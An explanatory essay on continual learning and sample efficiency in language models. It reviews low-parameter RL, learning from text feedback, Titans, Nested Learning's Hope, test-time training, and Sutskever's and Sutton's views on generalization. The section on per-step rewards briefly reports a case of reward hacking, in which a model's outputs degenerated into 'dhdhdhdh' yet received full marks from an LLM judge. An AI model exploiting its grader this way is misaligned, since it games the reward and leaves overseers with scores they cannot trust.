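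Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a model's 7.6 billion weights and trained only a few numbers, using fixed formulas to spread them through the network. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests after reinforcement learning.

| Numbers trained | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
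| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers, 208 bits in total, produced about two thirds of the full improvement. The first and last scores come from another study, so small differences in testing may affect the comparison. The paper gives the untrained model's score on GSM8K, one of the six tests, as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so its claim of a 15-point gain on that test is hard to assess.

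When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K instead, the model reached 83% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. They explain the difference by what each method has to store. A worked solution doesn't show which parts matter, so a model that imitates it also has to learn its wording and layout. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to right answers repeatedly coincide with higher rewards, while irrelevant ones average out. Imitation may also have been harder because the worked solutions came from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts.

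The results fit the limit on bits, but they don't suggest that a model can learn new skills from a couple of hundred bits. The 13 numbers mostly adjusted how the model used mathematics it already knew, and Morris and colleagues note that models of this family may have been pretrained on similar problems. The training also took about 205,000 attempts to set 208 bits (8,523 problems, eight attempts at each, three passes through the set), and an employee would need to learn from far fewer.

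### Whether a few bits can be enough

According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, the calculation counts bits correctly but doesn't account for what they are about. Most of the information in a web page helps a model predict that page's wording and does little to help it with a task such as fixing a program, whereas a reward concerns only success at the task. The essay points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal at every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning on those attempts. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should work much better.

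The essay also says that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, which would be impossible in pretraining. But steps are a poor unit for this comparison. Each step in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts, which would total about 5 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Ten steps would use about 50 million tokens, which is a small amount for pretraining but huge for someone learning a job.

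A few bits of relevant information are enough only if the model is already close to what it needs to learn. The essay accepts Patel's argument that pretraining must first raise the success rate, and says reinforcement learning could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the desired behaviour, such as records of agents at work, so that reinforcement learning has less to change. But an assistant in an unfamiliar job may have no such records to learn from.

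An attempt also contains information besides the reward, as Patel had pointed out to Sutton, and the standard policy gradient makes little use of that information. The model can respond to an error message later in the attempt, but the update depends on the final score and does not teach the model to predict or explain the message.

For long tasks, most of the useful information is of this kind. An employee who finished one project a week for six months, and heard only whether each was good enough, would receive at most 26 bits of information. Patel's editors plainly learned more than that about his audience. The limit is a good argument against learning a job from final results alone, but it doesn't apply to a method that also learns from what happens along the way.

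### Rewards for each step

One such method scores every step of an attempt. Patel asked Karpathy why developers hadn't replaced final rewards with step-by-step ones, since the problem was so obvious. Karpathy replied that checking a final answer only requires comparing it with the right one, while nobody has a simple rule for how much credit a partial solution deserves. Companies therefore ask a language model to judge partial solutions.

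A judge of this kind has billions of weights and rates some possible texts far too highly. Reinforcement learning searches for high ratings, so it tends to find those texts. Karpathy described a case in which a model's reward suddenly jumped until the model seemed to have solved every mathematics problem. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had never seen such a string in training and gave it full marks.

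Developers can add the nonsense to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy said this produces a new judge with new weaknesses, though he thought they might get harder to find after several rounds. He expected training against a judge to work for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He gave no measurements. A judge that compares a solution with a known answer may last longer than one without a known answer. Still, the problem would be worse for a model that keeps learning for years, since it would have much more time to find the judge's weaknesses.

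The value function from temporal-difference learning can also score steps. If its estimate of the chance of success drops from 40% to 10% after a step, that step gets −0.3, even if the model later recovers and finds the right answer. The value function learns these estimates from the same final rewards, so it makes better use of the available information but doesn't add any.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says that value functions do worse than simpler methods such as GRPO when used with language models. The essay suggests that a wrong value estimate does little harm to a network trained from scratch but easily damages one that pretraining has finely tuned. It cites no experiments for this explanation.

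### Learning from written criticism

A comment like "you forgot to carry the one" contains much more than one bit of information, and people already write many such comments to chatbots. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion weights attempt a problem, read a criticism of its answer, and try again. They wanted to improve the model's first attempts, made without any criticism, because users want a good answer the first time.

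Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts mostly failed to do this. The model got better at using criticism, but on most tasks its first attempts were about as good as those of a model trained without criticism. Song and colleagues therefore tried two additions. One trains the model to give its improved second answer on the first attempt. The other trains it to predict the criticism, which gives it something to learn even when every attempt fails. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about people who each either always lie or always tell the truth.

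| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from second answers | Predicting criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains were large on puzzles, where the training and test problems were very similar, and small on competition mathematics. Learning from second answers worked less well when the researchers replaced the criticism with only a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. But the critic was a model with 235 billion parameters, almost 30 times as large as the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from knowledge the learner lacked. A user who knows the job could also provide such criticism, but not for thousands of attempts.

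*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* does without a second attempt and a stronger critic. Its teacher, as described earlier, is a copy of the model that also sees feedback such as an error message. The teacher gives each token of the original answer a score:

score = log [probability with the feedback / probability without it]

In one example, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." This mainly affects the tokens that set the end of the range, so most scores are close to zero. If one of those tokens had a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.2 with it, its score would be log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Training lowers the probability of that token and leaves most of the others alone, whereas GRPO would penalize every token in the function equally.

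On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a model with 8 billion weights went from 27.9% to 48.8% with this method and to 41.2% with GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Averaging the scores into a single number for each attempt made the method do worse, but it still beat GRPO, so the feedback itself helped, and applying it to particular tokens helped further. However, the model appears to have practised on the same problems it was tested on, with only half of the final checks held back, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would do on new problems.

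A separate set of science and tool-use tasks did keep training and test questions apart. These tasks had no written feedback, so the copy of the model saw a successful attempt at the same question instead. The method averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Its advantage was largest in chemistry, but GRPO did better in biology after five hours of training.

The method depends on how well the model can recognize its own mistakes. It clearly beat GRPO with larger models, barely beat it with small ones, and did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion weights. It also needs a teacher that changes slowly. When the researchers used the current model as its own teacher without slowing its changes, training eventually broke down. These are early results on models far smaller than the leading ones, and self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO in later experiments, which is a reason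 for caution.

The method's main advantage is that it can learn before its first success. The researchers chose programming problems so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving one in 64 attempts. A right-or-wrong reward is useless before the first success, because every attempt scores zero. When the model updated its weights on the feedback after each failure, it needed about a third as many attempts to find a solution as when it simply kept trying or kept its earlier attempts in the context window. Each run used a single problem, so the researchers did not test whether learning from one problem would help with the next.

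## November 2025: architectures with a memory that updates as it reads

The methods described so far run extra training on a finished model. Researchers at Google attracted a lot of attention in late 2025 with a different approach, in which part of the network trains itself while the model reads. They posted the first of these designs, Titans, at the end of December 2024, and Nested Learning and its model, Hope, followed in November 2025.

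A network that stores what it reads in a fixed number of weights avoids the growing compute and memory demands of a long context window, but it has to compress the text and loses some of it.

Remembering a detail from a long input, such as a request to use pathlib made 500,000 tokens ago, is different from acquiring a skill, such as writing better code after six months on a project. Most experiments with these designs test memory for long inputs.

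### How Titans stores what it reads

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) uses ordinary attention, limited to a stretch of recent text, as the model's short-term memory. A small neural network, M, holds what came earlier. M's weights keep changing as the model reads, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, which are both lists of numbers. The key works like a label, and the value is what M should store under it. M's error is the squared distance between what it outputs for the key and the correct value:

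loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Two steps then update M's weights:

S ← ηS − θ∇loss

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient, ∇loss, points towards a higher loss, so subtracting it makes M more accurate. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it tends to be large when M's output is far from the right value. θ sets how much the gradient changes M.

The term ηS, called momentum, repeats part of the previous update. Without it, M might store the first moment of a surprising event and miss what came next, because the gradient can shrink quickly after a few large updates. The last term, α, controls how much M forgets, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The model sets η, θ and α separately for each token, and learns how to do so in pretraining.

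To recall something, the model computes a third list of numbers, a query, and runs it through M without changing the weights.

### How a new memory disturbs an old one

A very small memory shows what can go wrong. Suppose M is just two numbers, and its output for a key is M·k, the sum of the products of matching numbers. It starts at (0, 0), with θ = 0.25 and no momentum or forgetting. The gradient is 2(M·k − v)k, so the update is

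M ← M − 0.5 × (M·k − v) × k

The first key is (1, 0) and its value is 2. M outputs 0, which is 2 too low, so M becomes (1, 0). It now outputs 1 for this key, halfway to the right answer.

The second key is (0.6, 0.8) and its value is 0. M outputs 0.6, so the update gives

M = (1, 0) − 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.82, −0.24)

The output for the second key improves from 0.6 to 0.3, but the output for the first key falls from 1 to 0.82, further from its correct value, which is still 2.

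This interference happens because the two keys point in partly the same direction, and the same kind of overlap causes catastrophic forgetting. A second key of (0, 1) would have left the first memory intact, but with only two numbers per key, there is no room for a third key at right angles to both. A bigger network has more room, but a long enough text will fill it too.

With momentum of η = 0.5, the second step would also repeat half of the first update, giving M = (1.32, −0.24). The output for the first key would rise to 1.32, and the output for the second would stay at 0.6, so M would have made no progress on the second key.

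### What Titans could remember

Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on up to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, the two best versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense. An ordinary transformer scored 48.6%, and the best rival, which combined attention with a simpler kind of memory, scored 51.4%. These tests measure general ability and don't require the model to remember much or learn anything lasting.

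Other tests did measure memory. In one, the model had to find a word hidden in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The best version of Titans succeeded 95.2% of the time. Three rivals that also compress text into a fixed-size memory never did, but the comparison didn't include an ordinary transformer. Removing the forgetting term lowered accuracy on another long-text test from 92.7% to 85.6%, so discarding some material can help a model recall relevant information.

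On BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a very long document, a small Titans model beat GPT-4. However, the researchers had fine-tuned Titans for the task, but not GPT-4.

Google had not released the code for Titans when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own small version for *Titans Revisited*, so they had to guess at several details the original paper left out, such as the number of layers. On filling in missing words in news articles, their version got 5.51% right with the memory and 5.23% without it, while an ordinary model trained with the same computation got 5.58%. In a film recommendation test, adding the memory raised the score from 0.34 to 0.44, just short of an established method's 0.45.

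These results support the claim that the memory adds something to short-range attention, but not the claim that Titans generally beats a transformer. Di Nepi and colleagues mostly blame the need to cut the text into short chunks. They also tested only texts of at most 512 tokens, not the very long inputs that Titans was designed for.

One of their experiments more closely resembled learning after deployment. They froze the rest of the model and kept updating only the memory. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then it slowly got worse. They suspect this happened because the memory changed while the frozen parts kept producing keys and values in the old way. A model that gets fewer than 6% of words right is a poor test of the approach, but the explanation is plausible, and Hope's design happens to address the problem.

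### Nested Learning and layers that update at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning* that this kind of memory keeps nothing once the text is gone. A programming assistant built on Titans might follow a request to use pathlib through a very long session, but it would go back to os.path the next morning unless someone had saved its memory. Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

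Nested Learning describes a transformer as having parts that update at two extreme speeds. Attention adapts to every token, while the feedforward layers, which store much of the knowledge from pretraining, never change after training. The paper adds speeds in between with a "continuum memory system", which replaces each feedforward layer with a chain of layers that update at different intervals. While the model reads 8,192 tokens, for example, a layer that updates every 512 tokens changes 16 times, and one that updates every 2,048 changes four times.

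The fast layers adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned. Slower layers hold on to knowledge for longer, so they may still have what a fast layer has lost. In some versions of the design, they can also help restore it, because they set the fast layers' starting weights. This should work best for knowledge that keeps coming up. Slow layers also have limited capacity, so they delay interference but don't eliminate it.

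Behrouz and colleagues apply the same idea to optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes during training. Many optimizers use momentum, a running record of past gradients, like S in Titans. The researchers show that this record is mathematically the same as a small memory learning to compress the gradients, so ways of improving a memory can also improve an optimizer.

They tested this with M3, an optimizer that keeps one record that changes at every step and another that changes only occasionally. It trained image-recognition networks of 24 million and 86 million weights to a lower error than two standard optimizers, AdamW and Muon. It was slower than Muon at training language models. The experiment supports the theory but provides little evidence about learning on the job.

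Hope combines the chain of layers with a modified version of Titans. The matrices that produce keys and values stay fixed after pretraining in Titans, but Hope replaces them with small memories that also update as the model reads. It uses the same kind of memory to set how strongly the model learns and forgets. The text can therefore change how Hope learns as well as what it stores.

### Hope's memory for long texts

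Behrouz and colleagues trained two versions of Hope from scratch, one with 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and one with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. The table compares Hope with an ordinary transformer and with Titans. The first row gives the larger models' average on eight language and common-sense tests, and the other rows give results on recall tests.

| Test (% correct) | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
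|---|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| A number hidden in 16,000 tokens | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| One entry among many, in 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | 39.4 | 31.8 | 33.0 |

Hope improves on Titans throughout, but the transformer is still much better at finding an exact detail, because it keeps the whole text. Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), claims "superior memory management" for Hope on hidden-item tests. Its chart compares Hope only with other models that compress the text. A version of Hope with full attention scored 60.8% on the harder of the two hidden-item tests, about the same as the transformer.

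Compression is more useful when the text is too long for full attention. On BABILong, Hope still did well at 10 million tokens, while Titans dropped off after 1 million and much larger models such as GPT-4 failed by about 256,000. As before, the researchers had fine-tuned the small models for the task, and they note that all of them, including Hope, can do much worse without it.

Another result bears on Byrnes' argument that a fixed number of layers limits how far a transformer can build one new concept on another. In one test, Hope and a transformer had to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, a task in which each step can build on the last. Hope got every answer right, while the transformer failed. A memory that updates as it reads can carry a result forward as a fixed network can't. But this task requires carrying forward only one fact, whether the count is odd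 or even, while linear algebra requires many concepts that depend on each other.

### Learning categories and languages in turn

For the experiments closest to learning a skill, Behrouz and colleagues adapted Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They made the feedforward layers update at different speeds, then pretrained the models on another 15 billion tokens.

In one test, a model had to sort short texts into categories that it learned in stages. One set of texts contained customers' questions to a bank, in 77 categories such as resetting a PIN. Hope was more accurate than a Llama model that relied on in-context learning and two methods designed for continual learning. One method protects the weights that matter most for old tasks, and the other uses a separate learner outside the language model. Sorting questions is a narrow skill, and the researchers supplied the correct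 categories.

In a harder test, models learned Manchu and Kalamang from material in their context and then translated phrases into English. Hope matched or beat ordinary in-context learning when the models learned only one of the languages. When they learned one and then the other, the ordinary model's scores fell to roughly their level from pretraining alone, while Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores that in-context learning had achieved on each language separately.

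This is the best evidence that Hope can learn something like a skill without losing an earlier one. However, it covers only two languages. The translation test also came right after the learning, so it doesn't show whether Hope could still translate Manchu after a month of other work.

The researchers also tested the adapted models on questions about patient records and scientific papers in their context, to measure their memory for long inputs. Models with more levels of memory did better. The researchers did not compare Hope with Cartridges, a rival method that sometimes does better than ordinary in-context learning, because Hope uses more memory and the two methods need very different amounts of computation. It is therefore unclear whether Hope is the best way to get these gains.

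### Training on the text itself

In December 2025, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, proposed a simpler way for a model to learn as it reads. The model does the same exercise as in pretraining, predicting each next token, and updates its weights after about every 1,000 tokens:

W ← W − η × (average gradient of the prediction loss)

Attention covers the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can still use text that it hasn't yet trained on.

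This method partly answers Sutton's complaint that nothing surprises a language model in use, because an unexpected token changes the weights directly. In Titans, "surprise" means failing to reproduce a value that the model itself computed from the text. If the text includes a user's reply or a program's output, the model also learns from what happened after it acted. But the weight changes last only for that text, and Sutton wants an agent to keep what it learns.

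Continuing to train on the text is an old idea, and on its own it helps little. Ordinary pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, and those weights may not improve quickly with further training. Tandon and colleagues therefore include the updates in pretraining. For each training text, the model goes through the same updates it would make in use, and an outer round of training adjusts its starting weights to make the predictions along the way more accurate. This requires calculating how a change in the starting weights would affect every later update.

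They first tried this on a toy network with no attention, which without updates could use only the latest token to predict the next. Updating it on the text after ordinary pretraining barely improved its predictions. With rehearsal, its predictions on 128-token texts were almost as good as those of a transformer with full attention.

In the full-sized model, updates change only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of these has a second feedforward layer beside it that never changes, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Sparse memory fine-tuning has a similar safeguard.

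Tandon and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on 164 billion tokens. As the text grew to 128,000 tokens, their method continued to predict the next token slightly better than full attention, while two rivals with compressed memories, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind. It was also 2.7 times faster than full attention at that length, because the computation for each new token doesn't grow with the text.

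They also compared their method with the kind of key-value memory that Titans uses, in models with 760 million weights. The prediction loss was 2.827 with short-range attention alone, 2.818 with a key-value memory and 2.805 with their method. The differences are small, but they consider any difference above 0.001 meaningful.

Tandon and colleagues call their work continual learning, and compare it to a student who has forgotten the words of her first machine learning lecture but kept the intuition. The comparison describes their goal better than their results, because better prediction shows that the model made good use of a long text, but not that it could do a task it couldn't do before. The text was also about as long as two or three of the software conversations that Dennis and colleagues used, which is far less than years of experience.

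Other developers have borrowed the idea of memory that updates at several speeds without changing any weights. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), agents store earlier prompts and responses in a medium-term and a long-term cache. On a set of 310 prompts, they found a match 47.7% of the time. These caches are a form of written memory and don't test whether Hope's architecture works.

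### Old ideas, small models

Bing Liu told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning "was already around" and that it wasn't a breakthrough. He thought Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

He is right that the idea is old. Behrouz and colleagues cite work from 1987 and 1992 on networks with fast-changing weights. But the idea's age isn't a strong objection, because an old idea can still become useful when someone finds a better way to train it, as Tandon and colleagues' toy network shows.

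Liu's point about forgetting is more serious, and Behrouz and colleagues largely accept it. They write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network's capacity is limited, and they call Nested Learning a roadmap. Google had claimed more in its announcement, presenting the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" the problem.

Liu also warned that a model with several parts learning at once could become very hard to control, because it would be difficult to tell which part had made a mistake. A wrong answer from Hope could come from what it stored, how it produced its keys, or any layer in the chain. Resetting the model to its starting weights after each text limits the damage, but a version that kept what it learned would lose that protection.

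The roboticist Chris Paxton objected that the experiments were too small. He compared Hope's 760 million to 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and said Hope seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The adapted Llama models partly address this objection by showing that developers can add such a memory to an existing model of 8 billion weights, though that is still less than a hundredth of Gemini 3 Pro's estimated size.

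When an investor asked Behrouz how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". According to Transformer, Karpathy thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution.

Transformer also noted that Google hadn't tested whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Shibhansh Dohare, who led the *Nature* study on loss of plasticity, said many academics also want continual learning for robots, which face a far wider range of situations than a model that only reads text. Even for text, a test of Patel's complaint would need to last much longer than these experiments. Hope could edit transcripts for several weeks, receive corrections and then start a new episode with an empty context window. Comparing it with a copy that had its original weights and a good set of notes would show whether the changed weights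 had added anything.

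## November 2025: Sutskever names poor generalization as the deeper gap

On 25 November 2025, Patel published *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview in which the Safe Superintelligence founder agreed that continual learning is important but named a more basic weakness. He said current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations. The architectures Google published that month could help a model retain more of what it reads, but a model that remembers a lesson can still fail to apply it to a new case.

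### High test scores and simple mistakes

Sutskever was puzzled that models do so well on difficult tests while their effect on the economy lags far behind. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first bug.

One possible explanation, which Sutskever called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The other is that developers, who use all the text they can get for pretraining, have to choose which practice environments to build for reinforcement learning. Sutskever thinks they often take inspiration from the tests they want the next model to do well on, probably without meaning to. If models also generalize poorly, this training will raise test scores but improve ordinary work much less.

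Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever written and generate variations.

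Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", and that he had known one at university. The comparison therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two students. The second may learn in a better way, or may already have had years of experience in mathematics and puzzles that made programming easy.

### Emotions as a value function

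Sutskever had read about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions contribute to the human value function, a person's running estimate of how well things are going.

He gave the same explanation for how people learn to drive. A teenager can learn in about ten hours of practice without a teacher scoring each turn, because she can already sense how badly she is driving. Sutskever considers this sense very robust in people, apart from exceptions such as addiction.

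When Patel pointed out that DeepSeek's researchers had thought it might be hard to estimate the value of a half-finished solution, Sutskever replied that deep learning could do it. But he also said that developers can achieve anything they could with a value function without one, only more slowly. So a better value function would reduce the practice a model needs, but it might not help the model apply a lesson to other work. The brain-damaged man is also weak evidence about learning, since his reported difficulty was with making decisions.

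### A fast learner instead of a finished worker

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people. It began as a reaction to programs that could play chess and do nothing else, and pretraining reinforced it by improving models at nearly everything at once. By this standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most of the relevant knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

Sutskever imagined a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. A company would put it to work, and it would learn each job partly by trial and error. Patel raised his idea from June that copies of one model could learn every job and pool what they learned. Sutskever called the argument valid, but his intuition was that companies would specialize, because each would have spent heavily on getting good at something and rivals would not want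 to learn it from scratch.

Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045. Patel's date of 2032 and Karpathy's estimate of a decade both fall within this range. Sutskever thought existing methods would make some further progress and then "peter out", though companies could still earn enormous revenues from them. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

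Sutskever said that he had opinions about the missing principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether he is close to a solution. He also has a commercial interest in the claim that new ideas matter more than scale, because his company had raised $3 billion and its larger rivals were spending far more.

### Why daily updates would not be enough

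Patel divided the problem into two questions, asking why models need so much more data than people and why they are so hard to teach even apart from that. In June he had used his editors to illustrate the second question. This time he used the researchers Sutskever mentors, who learn how Sutskever thinks by talking with him and reading his code.

Suppose an assistant trains on its user's corrections every night and never forgets anything. If it needs 2,000 examples to learn which podcast clips will appeal to an audience, and the user judges ten clips a week, learning will take almost four years. If what it learns applies only to interviews with scientists, it may have to start again for interviews with historians. Right-or-wrong rewards make this harder because each carries at most one bit of information.

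Now suppose the assistant could learn the same thing from ten examples but forgot it overnight. The user could save the examples and show them again each morning. Many such lessons would eventually overfill the context window, so permanent learning would still be useful, but the assistant could do the job until then. This is a good reason to consider generalization the more basic problem.

### What gradient descent does not provide

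Two months earlier, Sutton had told Patel that researchers have few automatic ways to make a network generalize well, and that modern deep learning uses none of them. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Sutton said it will find a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works on new problems.

A model with two weights shows what he meant. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correct output of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1). If only x₁ matters, the correct weights are (2, 0), and the model will output 1 instead of 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

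If the model had instead started at (1.5, 0), the same procedure would have ended at (1.75, 0.25) and given 1.75 for the new case. Gradient descent does tend to find solutions near its starting point, but this helps only if the starting point is good. Pretraining may provide a good one, which is the main reply to Sutton.

Sutton regards catastrophic forgetting as a form of bad generalization, in which training on one case worsens the network's behaviour on others. Patel objected that models had gone from failing at basic mathematics to solving Olympiad problems, and that coding agents were choosing better designs. Sutton answered that some problems have only one kind of solution, so a model can solve them without having to choose a good one. When a problem has several kinds of solution, he said, researchers adjust the system until it finds one that generalizes.

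Whether the algorithm or the researchers deserve the credit hardly matters for a finished product, but it matters more for a system that learns on the job, because no researcher will be there to adjust the system when it draws the wrong lesson from a user's correction.

### How much data and computation people use

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) starts from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That comes to 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the paper rounds up to 100 million. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the ratio in words is closer to 110,000. It would be several times higher using the lowest estimate for children.

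The gap in computation is much smaller. In his comment on Patel's June essay, Greenblatt put the computation of a human lifetime at "maybe" 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, about 3,300 times as many. Llama 3 itself used less. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| | Words or tokens | Operations |
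|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 million | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ratio | 150,000 | 21 |

On these figures, a person uses about 7,000 times as much computation per word. That exaggerates the difference, since most of what a brain does has nothing to do with words, and the word count covers only childhood. The estimate for the brain could also be far off, and Sutskever mentioned that neurons might compute more than researchers think. Still, people may learn from so little data partly because they use more computation on each piece of it. Greenblatt similarly concluded that AI might match human sample efficiency only by using more computation on each example.

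### Evolution and the other senses

Karpathy had argued that evolution gives animals much of their ability at birth. Sutskever accepts this as a likely explanation for human skill at seeing and moving. He gives the example that at five he could probably recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming, and people still learn both reliably. He takes this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period". The argument is plausible but not conclusive, since abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as spatial reasoning, could also help with mathematics.

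Patel had told Karpathy that evolution supplies a way of learning, not the knowledge itself. In June 2026, he supported this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* by noting that the human genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to contain anything like the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Even if pretraining merely catches up with evolution, he added, this doesn't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each further skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

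Children also take in far more than words. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that what a child sees, hears and feels may amount to as many tokens as a leading model's training text. Patel's estimate is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The total depends on how much of this very repetitive sensory input one counts.

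Patel and Byrnes both reply that people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Most sensory data is visual, so the amount of it can't be what makes people learn well. The objection doesn't rule out a smaller role for experience outside language, because a blind child still handles objects and learns the effects of her actions through other senses, such as touch and hearing.

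### Whether a bigger model would need less data

Bricken had told Patel that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that models are still small compared with a human brain. Patel tested how much of the gap size could explain, using the scaling law from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. If a developer divides computation between N and D in the best way, the middle term is β/α times the last one. With the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is 0.82. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term, so the last term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The amount of data could then fall by a factor of

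1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, which is far too small to explain a 150,000-fold gap. However, the formula comes from ordinary training runs and may not hold for a network of such extreme proportions. On this evidence, size can contribute to human sample efficiency but can't fully account for it.

### What a learner already knows

The LessWrong essay's strongest argument is about comparisons between experienced people and untrained networks. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game to hide the visual cues people normally use to recognize ladders, monsters and keys. Players needed less than two minutes for the original game but more than 20 for the altered one, which they explored almost at random. Much of their apparent speed at learning the original had come from already knowing what such objects usually do.

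A pretrained model has a similar advantage. It can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. The essay therefore describes a teenager's driving lessons as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining.

Byrnes answered in the comments that this comparison still favours the brain. He said no known algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, the self-driving companies would have used it. The essayist gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this, and it would still require far more driving practice than 30 hours.

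That program, EfficientZero V2, builds a model of its surroundings and practises inside it. After about two hours of play on each game in a set of Atari games, its average score is above the human baseline, though it still does badly at some games that need long exploration. Patel noted that an earlier version plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. Byrnes thinks a fair comparison with people should count that practice. But real experience is scarce when learning on the job, so an assistant that could practise inside a model would be useful even if it needed millions of attempts. It would first need an accurate model of the office, which is much harder to build than a model of an Atari game.

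### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers have also directly tested how much a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Transcribed or scripted speech made up more than half of the text that Warstadt and colleagues supplied for the first contest.

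The winning models beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words, on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding. This shows that a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn much of a language's structure. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the contest as focused on particular syntactic benchmarks, so the winners did not have to hold a conversation, write software or know much about the world.

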